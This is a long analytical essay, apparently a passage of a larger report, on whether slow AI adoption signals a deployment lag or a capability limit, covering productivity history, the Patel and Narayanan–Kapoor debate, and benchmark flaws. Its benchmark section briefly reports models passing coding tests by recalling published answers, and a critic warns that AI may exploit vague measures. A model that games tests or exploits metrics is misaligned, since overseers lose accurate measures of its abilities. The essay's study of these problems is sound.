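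But the plateau ended. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, had used high-pressure steam in the tin mines since early in the century. Their engines were uneconomic in Lancashire, where coal was cheap and mills needed steady power, until a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. By 1870 the cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8. Someone looking only at Manchester in 1830 could have correctly identified the plateau but wrongly assumed that it would last.

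### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth then slowed further, even as offices were filling up with personal computers. David reports that US labour productivity grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

This was at least two puzzles, though people often treat it as one. The first was why productivity growth had collapsed, and the second was why computers had not made up for it. On a measure that adjusts for the quality of workers and equipment, total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, and then by 0.04% a year until 1989. The slowdown began well before the personal computer, so slow adoption of personal computers can't have started it.

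Some of the productivity slowdown could have been measurement error. The US economy was moving towards services such as finance, whose output is hard to measure, but this shift explains only about 12% of the slowdown in two calculations David cites, one of which uses deliberately extreme assumptions. David thought the rapid turnover of new products was a more promising explanation. New products may have grown from about 9% to 46% of what an average US supermarket stocked between 1975 and 1992. Statisticians tended to add them to price indices only after their steepest price falls, though nobody had shown that the resulting error was large enough to matter.

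That leaves two main explanations. David's is that firms were still reorganising. Many companies had bought personal computers without changing how they worked, and often used them as terminals for an existing mainframe, much as early electrified factories had kept their shafts. The machines also created work. Writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and technical support, and few firms tracked what all this cost. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), cites evidence that investment in information technology took about a decade to raise measured productivity in the industries that invested, which fits David's explanation.

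The competing explanation is that computers were still too few and too weak to matter much. Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year between 1987 and 1993, after allowing for quality, and that of software by 15%. But hardware accounted for only about 0.9% of national income, and software 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share gives contributions of 0.15 and 0.11 percentage points. Together they added about 0.26 points to annual growth, an effect small enough to explain without any failure of management.

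Sichel and Stephen Oliner, also at the Federal Reserve, later extended these accounts through the boom of the late 1990s. Crafts reproduces their figures for US businesses outside farming. These figures also cover telecommunications equipment.

| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
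| Efficiency gains in producing that technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

The bottom row rises by 0.89 points between the early and late 1990s, and the first two rows account for all of it. "Everything else" barely changed, though one might expect it to have risen too if firms had finally been benefiting from reorganisation, since growth accountants record gains there that don't come from equipment firms have paid for. The boom also depended partly on capability, because the companies making computers, software and telecoms equipment were becoming more efficient at an accelerating rate, which made it worthwhile for everyone else to buy more of their products.

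This favours Oliner and Sichel, but it doesn't refute David. Growth accounting assumes that a computer earns a normal return. If computers earned that return only because firms had learned to use them, growth accounting would attribute the resulting growth to the computers and none of it to the learning. And as David argued against Sichel, a small contribution from computers doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed.

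Crafts thinks the real puzzle may be why people expected so much so soon. Information technology added 0.68 points a year to US productivity growth even in 1974–90, when people were complaining about it, whereas steam never added more than 0.41 to Britain's. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and had no equivalent for steam. But Crafts had also compared computers with electricity in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), and again judged the contribution of computers before 1995 to be relatively large.

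The boom was also short. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson noted in a 2017 chapter that US labour productivity growth fell by more than half after about 2004. Yet computers were still improving, and smartphones and cloud computing had hardly begun to spread. A technology's effect on growth can evidently fade while its capability and adoption are still rising. So even if AI has a deployment lag ahead of it, decades of fast growth may not follow.

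### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation could make productivity look worst just when firms are working hardest to adopt a new technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed this idea in a later paper and called the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs above where it started.

The dip comes from how national accountants classify spending. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, gives the example of a company that spends $100 million on a new factory. Accountants record this as investment, which is part of the economy's output. If the company instead spends $100 million on developing an AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff, they treat much of it as an ordinary running cost. The company has built something valuable in both cases, but much of what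 it built in the second isn't counted as output.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys an AI tool that never improves. For two years it takes ten workers off production to redesign its processes around the tool. In the fourth year everyone returns to production, and output per worker is 15% higher than at the start.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation | Measured output per worker |
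|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $11.5m | $11.5m | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the new processes they are creating. If those processes are worth as much as the lost goods, $1 million a year, true productivity has not fallen.

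The error reverses in the fourth year. Measured output per worker rises 28% from the year before, while the true increase is 15%. Part of that 15% is a return on the $2 million the firm invested in its processes. If such an investment normally has to earn 20% a year, $0.4 million of the extra $1.5 million in output is an ordinary return and only $1.1 million is a gain in efficiency. Statisticians who never recorded the investment will credit the full $1.5 million to total factor productivity.

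The effect on a whole economy depends on how fast this hidden investment is growing. If firms had always put a tenth of their workers into reorganisation, measured productivity would be too low every year, but its growth rate would be about right. The distortion is greatest when many firms start reorganising at once, as they might after a new general-purpose technology arrives.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat a dip in productivity as proof that a technology has failed, but it can also be used to excuse one that has. Suppose the firm's redesign is useless, and its workers return in the fourth year and produce $10 million of goods, as before. The first three rows of the table would be the same. Before the fourth year, the only way to tell this firm from the successful one is to look inside both and check whether the new processes work.

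Some firms that adopted AI earlier seem to have lost productivity in the short term before seeing longer-run gains. Brault and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Kristina McElheran and co-authors that found this pattern among adopters in a sample of tens of thousands of US manufacturing plants and firms. This evidence is much closer to the present question than the history of earlier technologies. But a 2025 study can observe longer-run gains only from systems installed some years before, so its findings apply more to earlier industrial AI than to today's chatbots and agents. Brault and colleagues also note that early adopters tend to be large and technically skilled, so other firms may see a deeper dip or a slower recovery. If the AI tools improved during those years, that may explain some of the recovery.

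### How far the comparison with AI holds

Economic historians study steam, electricity and computers because they succeeded. Few people study technologies that started slowly and then failed. Suppose twenty technologies each had a disappointing first decade and five went on to transform the economy. A historian who studied only those five would see every disappointing start followed by success, when the true success rate was one in four. If successful and failed technologies both start slowly, a slow start is almost no evidence of whether AI will succeed.

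This bias is built into the idea of a general-purpose technology. One common definition, which Crafts quotes, requires that the technology "eventually comes to be widely used". By that definition, nobody can know that something is a general-purpose technology until it has spread, so it is circular to predict that AI will spread because it is one. David and Wright made a related complaint in 1999, when other scholars' lists of these technologies had grown to include lasers and flexible manufacturing. They doubted that history was long enough to contain so many revolutions.

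David, who did more than anyone to popularise the comparison between computers and electricity, warned that close numerical matches between the two are probably coincidences. One of the closest is in how quickly each technology spread. The share of factory horsepower in motors that drove individual tools and machinery grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914. Computers' share of the services that US firms got from all their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, with the last few years extrapolated. The computer figure is also adjusted for quality, so it reflects better computers as well as wider deployment.

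David thought the history justified patience in 1990, when many people had already decided computers were a disappointment. It did not show that a surge was coming, or when. He also stressed that firms can waste years on approaches that fail during such transitions, and that the benefits depend on choices people have yet to make.

Self-driving cars, one of the 2017 chapter's examples of how AI could raise productivity, show that assuming a lag can badly mislead. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, Nevada passed a law allowing such cars in 2011, and in 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be using them within five years. The project's successor, Waymo, didn't open a service with no human driver to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

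Slow adopters can't explain most of that delay. Google was building the technology and planned to run it, so it had no reluctant customers to persuade and no old factory to tear down. Its problem was that driving well almost all of the time is not good enough. If a taxi covers 200 miles a day and needs a human to take over once every 1,000 miles, it needs help every five days, so someone has to sit in it all the time and the company saves no labour. If engineers make it a hundred times more reliable, it needs help about once every 500 days, which may still be too often if each failure could kill someone. Regulation, mapping and vehicle prices also slowed things down, but there would have been no driverless taxis in 2012 even without them, so an observer impressed by the demonstrations would have been mostly wrong to blame the delay on cautious regulators.

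So years of progress had almost no economic effect, as at the law firm waiting for more reliable drafts. The same could be true of AI systems that do most of a job well but still need a person to check everything.

If AI has a deployment lag, history offers little guidance on how long it will last. The usual figures are about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and ten for computers, but they measure different things, so they are poor evidence that lags are shrinking rapidly. The 80 years run from Watt's engine, although older steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for decades. The ten years for computers run from a firm's investment to the effect on its industry's productivity. Counting from the microprocessor, which dates from about 1971, to the acceleration in productivity after 1995 gives about 25 years.

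Brault and colleagues point out that developers can deliver software over the internet at almost no cost, which is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. Nobody has to lay cables to every office or wait for a new building, and the need for these slowed the adoption of electricity. But training people and redesigning their work may take as long as ever.

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, found that expertise spreads slowly even in the modern economy. They searched patents, job postings and companies' calls with investors for phrases associated with new technologies, then used those phrases to track where firms were hiring people to work with them. Hiring began in a few places and took around 50 years to spread fully across the United States, with high-skilled jobs spreading most slowly. This suggests that the specialists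 who could help firms reorganise around AI may be scarce outside a few cities for a long time. It doesn't imply that AI adoption will take 50 years, because a firm can use a chatbot without hiring anyone to build one. The study concentrated on technologies that turned out to matter economically, so it doesn't show how often a slow start ends in success.

The 1990s are the most recent precedent. In May 2026, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared them with the present, according to *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026). They found that US labour productivity has recently grown well while total factor productivity has not. Labour productivity also began to pull ahead of total factor productivity in about mid-1996, several years before the full benefits of the internet showed up in the data. The researchers wrote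 that if the present resembles the mid-1990s, a boom may already have begun.

Extra equipment alone can open such a gap, so the gap would also appear if firms were buying a lot of AI equipment that will never pay off, whether because the models stop improving or because nobody finds a good use for them. The comparison shows that the current figures are compatible with a coming boom, but it doesn't show how likely a boom is.

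Better data may take years to arrive. According to Brault and colleagues, statisticians later revised their estimates of labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom substantially upward, so even people watching the right series at the time saw numbers that were too low.

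## The argument over whether slow adoption proves missing capability

Manufacturers got the full benefit of electric motors only after rebuilding their factories around them. An AI system that could do everything a skilled person does might need much less preparation, because firms already know how to put skilled people to work. Some writers therefore argue that if firms are slow to use AI, the AI must lack something that workers have.

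### The comparison with new hires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the comparison with immigrants. Byrnes wrote that anyone who expects AI to spread slowly should ask how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial" immigrants manage to join the economy immediately, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do whatever they do. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) requires AGI to be able to do the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. Byrnes says plainly that no such system exists yet, so the comparison was a prediction about a future technology.

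Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, ran the argument backwards to explain the present. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called slow diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse people make for models that can't do most jobs. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Firms hire skilled newcomers all the time and soon get useful work from them.
2. An AI with all of a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could run more without risking a bad hire.
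3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would gladly spend trillions on such an AI.
4. Developers' revenue is about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) too low for that to be happening.
5. So today's models lack some of a skilled worker's abilities.

Models can have the capability shortfall Patel argued they have and still be improving, and he thought they were. He wrote that they were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as pessimists predicted, and he expected AGI within a decade or two.

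The five steps also don't identify the missing ability. Patel suggests it is continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) says he spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A model began to pick up his preferences during a session, then lost them when it ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

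In December he added the case of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but argued that a new lab member learns the task without anyone building a training pipeline, and that most jobs contain many small tasks like it, which keep changing.

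The podcast is only one small business, and the models date from mid-2025. But Patel wanted the tools to work and had no compliance department to satisfy, so most of the usual reasons for a deployment lag didn't apply.

### Where the comparison fails

Hiring people is easy partly because many institutions support it. A new accountant has a qualification and references, can lose the right to practise, and makes the kinds of mistakes that auditors and insurers have seen for decades. Few equivalents exist for AI. Even skilled people face delays when their credentials aren't accepted. Most US states make foreign-trained surgeons pass exams and repeat years of hospital training before they can operate, even though they may be as good as any local surgeon, so the delay isn't evidence that they lack skill.

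Legal responsibility makes less difference in ordinary jobs, because employers are already liable for most mistakes their staff make at work. It matters more where the law requires a particular person to sign off a prescription, an audit or a bridge design.

Being able to copy a vetted model has drawbacks as well as benefits. If an accountant gets one tax return in 100 wrong and a colleague catches nine out of ten of those errors, one return in 1,000 is still wrong. A second copy of a model might share the first one's blind spots. If the model made errors as often as the accountant and its copy caught only half of them, one return in 200 would still be wrong. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a careful firm would have to keep repeating the vetting.

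Byrnes's definition of AGI suggests a good reply to much of this. Immigrants start companies as well as join them, and a true AGI could do the same, perhaps with a human partner to sign the documents. An accountancy firm that refused to use it would lose clients to a start-up that relied on it. If that's right, the habits of established firms can delay the adoption of such an AI for long only where new firms struggle to enter the market. Slow adoption in software or advertising, where almost anyone can start a business, is then fairly good evidence of missing capability, but in medicine or aviation it is very weak evidence.

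Low revenue is weaker evidence of missing ability than it looks, because competition could push the price of AI work far below the wage for the same work. If AI did $10 trillion worth of work at a hundredth of the human wage, developers would earn only $100 billion, even with no ability missing. Low prices explain some of the gap between revenue and the wage bill, but hardly all of it.

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put the hiring comparison to Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and doesn't come only from the limits of the models. For example, he said any developer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company, which has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks.

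This is useful evidence because the tool is the same in both cases, so most of the difference in timing should come from the customers. Some of it could still reflect capability, if the tool works less well on a large firm's old software. Amodei also has a commercial reason to blame customers rather than the product. But he was describing a lag of months, and said that AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies. In the same interview he put Anthropic's revenue at $9–10 billion in 2025, up from about $1 billion the year before. Patel put the world's wages at over $50 trillion, about 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue. Revenue would close that gap if it grew tenfold a year for another four years. Amodei doesn't expect that rate to continue, but low revenue relative to wages isn't enough to show that uptake is slow.

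Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that models fall short of a complete worker. A model that could do 40% of the economy's tasks would fail Patel's test, and if firms used it for 4% of tasks, the deployment lag would still be very large.

The size of the lag in 2025 is a separate dispute. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar work should be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped completely, because it would be easy enough to collect training data for each task. Patel guessed in June 2025 that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. Neither gave a calculation. But Patel's upper limit still allows for AI doing far more than it was at the time, so his view is compatible with a substantial lag.

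### The case for slow diffusion

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, however fast AI methods improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with decisions where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They see this as a lag of decades, caused largely by concern for safety. But this is a lag only if newer methods would do better. If chance plays such a large part in reoffending that no method predicts it well, courts have lost little by keeping the old ones.

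Their example from medicine is a tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Hospitals that had waited to adopt the tool would have been right to do so because it didn't work, and their delay would not have meant they were slow to change. But hospitals can't easily tell in advance whether a tool works, so they may also wait to adopt one that does, and the time they spend finding out is a deployment lag.

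The essay mentions liability only as one of several ways for regulators to make companies bear the cost of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that caution can help a company succeed. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause this difference in success, which would mean that slow deployment is sometimes good for business, though a handful of companies is a small sample.

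The gap between capability and reliability, which delayed driverless taxis, is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Closing it can require real-world experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers couldn't safely let each new version drive everywhere and learn from its crashes. They expect the same problem, in milder form, with AI agents that book travel or handle customer service.

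Organisations are slow to adopt AI for other reasons too. Much of a firm's knowledge is only in its employees' heads, so developers may have to learn how to apply AI separately in each industry, or even in each company. Privacy rules can stop developers from pooling what they learn. Staff also need time to change their habits and learn which mistakes to watch for.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that reliability is a problem and that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields, but criticizes them for using these points to play down AI's impact.

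A more serious worry is that the diffusion view could explain almost anything. If adoption is slow, that fits the theory. If millions of people start using chatbots, its defenders can answer that people use them for only a few hours, or only for tasks where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor made two concrete predictions in 2025, but both are about capability. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if an AI beat every human forecaster, hospitals could still take years to adopt it.

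They come closer to a real test when they write that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and that the rate of adoption would remain a key thing to track. A few clear cases of rapid adoption would count against their view, but they don't specify how many cases it would take or how fast adoption would have to be.

Patel's position had a similar weakness. In December 2025 he wrote that the lack of trillions in revenue "clearly reveals" that his earlier definition of AGI had been too narrow. If AGI means whatever earns trillions, low revenue proves by definition that AGI is missing, regardless of what firms are doing. But Patel had also given even odds on predictions with dates, which can turn out to be false. One was that by 2028 an AI could do his business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for receipts. Another was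 that by 2032 an AI video editor could learn as much about his preferences in six months as a human would.

### Whether reliability counts as capability

Part of this dispute is about words. Narayanan's slides list the reliability problem under a "big gap between models and products", treating it as an obstacle that comes after capability, while Patel treats it as a defect in the models. Patel's label fits an error-prone model better, because the first section's definition of capability includes acceptable quality. Under that definition, much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence, including the self-driving cars, is evidence of a shortfall in capability.

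Ease of integration is harder to classify because the classification depends on how often someone has to repeat the set-up. Suppose training a model to recognise macrophages on one lab's slides costs $30,000 and saves $3,000 of staff time before the lab changes how it prepares its slides. The model can't do that task at an acceptable cost, so this is a capability shortfall. If 100 labs prepared their slides in the same way and kept doing so, each would pay $300, save $3,000 a year and recover its money in about five weeks. The capability would then exist, and any further delay would be a deployment lag.

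| Obstacle | Patel's account | Narayanan and Kapoor's account | Category under this definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many errors | Models lack basic abilities | A gap between models and products | Capability shortfall |
| Knowledge nobody has written down | Models can't learn on the job | Each organisation has to learn how to apply AI | Shortfall if someone must keep teaching the model; lag if one set-up is enough |
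| Legal and security approval | Minor, since hiring people is a hassle too | Institutions change slowly | Deployment lag |

The two sides are closest in the second row. Both have noticed that firms rely on unwritten knowledge that models struggle to pick up. But Patel thinks developers can solve the problem once, for everyone, by building a model that learns as people do, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough would work across all contexts.

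Patel's argument implies that firms would adopt models very quickly if the models became reliable and learned on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect years of further delay even then. The definition can't settle this disagreement, and evidence about today's imperfect models can't show directly who is right.

### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026, Patel gave a much shorter forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

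One reason was progress in mathematics, where AI struggled with high-school competitions in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 2026. Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI developers mostly want models to train more efficiently or perform better, and they can measure both.

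He also cited evidence from inside the companies. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily use of AI coding agents among the top tenth of researchers by usage rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. The OpenAI figure measures how much the researchers used AI, not what they achieved.

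The Anthropic figure is also relevant to the argument about hiring. Use of the models rose very quickly once they could do the work, as Patel would expect. But Anthropic is probably among the fastest adopters anywhere, because it builds the models, employs people who know them well and has strong reasons to use them.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) stands by his explanation of slow adoption. He says that missing learning abilities limit how productive AI can be, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he now expects developers to fix this sooner. He thinks automated AI researchers could make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years.

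This reverses a view he held strongly. In December 2025 he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI, and he compared the idea to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume.

The new forecast depends on AI being able to measure its progress towards learning on the job. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't exploit is most of the work. Patel suggested measures such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That does test learning from experience, but games have scores, unlike a podcast host's taste in editing, so success at them would be encouraging but incomplete evidence.

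Other forecasters disagree widely about the timing. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil is more cautious than Patel. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

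### What each side now predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position much less. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that their framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. This condition identifies what could end the framework's usefulness, but it also makes the framework harder to refute. If AI transformed the economy in 2029 after a burst of self-improvement, defenders could say the framework had been right until then. Narayanan partly limits this defense by also predicting that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

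In their latest joint statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research group to study what limits AI's effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than capabilities will. So neither side of this argument believes in a capability plateau. Kapoor and his colleagues use "bottleneck" for both slow organisations and clinical trials. But trials could hold back new medicines even if every drug company used AI, so they are a weak link rather than a deployment lag.

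They also describe a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This evidence of a capability shortfall gives some support to Patel's account of the present. It also counts against his new forecast, at least until newer agents do better.

For now, both views predict rapidly rising test scores and patchy adoption. Their predictions diverge once a model can learn an unfamiliar job as well as a person can. Patel's argument implies that adoption would then surge across many occupations within a year or two, even at firms that haven't reorganised. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect consequential work to take much longer to change, with more and more people employed to specify and supervise what AI does.

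The group plans to repeat its tests with newer agents, which could provide an early sign. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers and research organisations outside the AI companies start using the agents within months, that would support Patel's view. If those organisations take many years to do so, even with money to spend and few rules to follow, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

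## What capability benchmarks show about a plateau

Neither side of the argument about slow adoption thinks the models have stopped improving. The main evidence that they are still improving comes from benchmarks, which can mislead in both directions. Scores level off when a test runs out of hard questions, which is called benchmark saturation and looks just like a plateau. Scores can also rise without the model becoming much more useful if developers train it on the test's questions or very similar material.

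### How one test misled in both directions

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, had both problems at once. It consists of 500 real tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. It then writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) noted that after large early gains, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct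 fix that uses any other name fails.

That share of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. Later models may therefore have been able to beat the best score by only about three points, however much more capable they were.

Other scores were too high because the original fixes are public and developers train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which may have raised its score by as much as 6.2 percentage points. One problem required a setting that its description left out, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce published fixes or exact details of some problems. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected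 how much of the test was in a model's training data, and stopped reporting scores on the test.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some were instead too easy because their tests accepted incomplete fixes, but human reviewers named this as the main problem in only 9.4% of tasks. Models must therefore also have passed some tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, either by guessing correctly or by having seen the answers.

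Progress appeared to have nearly stopped on one coding test but to be very fast on its replacement. Neither score was a reliable measure of how fast the models were improving.

### Many tests on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. This makes it hard to track progress over longer periods with any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

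Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the method estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of tests together. A model ranks higher if it does well on hard tests, and a test counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Each test gets an S-shaped curve that relates capability to the expected score. In its simplest form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(m − d)))

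where m is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability.

Suppose the best model improves by exactly 14 points a year, and a is 0.1 for two tests with difficulties of 130 and 160.

| Year | Best model's capability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 2 | 164 | 97% | 60% |
| 3 | 178 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 192 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

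On the easier test, progress seems to end by the third year. Scores on the harder test rise a lot that year but start to flatten in the fourth. Capability rises at the same rate throughout, and the index can show this as long as Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

In September 2026 Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Its newsletter of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from an earlier high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the trend rate. Epoch said the new score was above the trend, and within a week it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Two strong releases are too few to establish a faster trend, but they clearly don't fit a plateau.

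The index is less precise when a model scores near the top of the available tests. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a toy model on Epoch's scale. One test score gave a capability estimate of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75 points, while a score of 95% on the same test gave an estimate of 176, plus or minus 4. At a rate of 14 points a year, those margins equal about three weeks and more than three months of progress, respectively.

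A single number also hides uneven skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly everything right on certain tests of abstract reasoning but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test. The index can therefore show that models are improving quickly, but not how close they are to doing any particular job.

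### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take to complete tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. They found a horizon of around 110 minutes for models such as o3.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people, mostly programmers and machine-learning engineers, to do the tasks and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long, or that it has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5,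 released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. A revision in January 2026, with longer tasks and fewer flawed ones, showed much faster recent growth. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results, in which models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week and horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year.

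A rough check gives a similar answer. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to a 40-hour week takes a little over four doublings, and METR's update came 15 months after GPT-5. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

For much of 2026, METR could not have detected a plateau. Its *Progress Report* (2026) said in February that METR's tasks were nearly saturated, and by May METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in its November update, but had to estimate how long people would take to do them.

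Multiplying task length by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it tenfold again to 5 hours. While horizons were rising through the 2-to-30-minute range, their growth exaggerated how fast models were improving, and a slowdown just afterwards would have been partly illusory. Recent horizons are well above that range.

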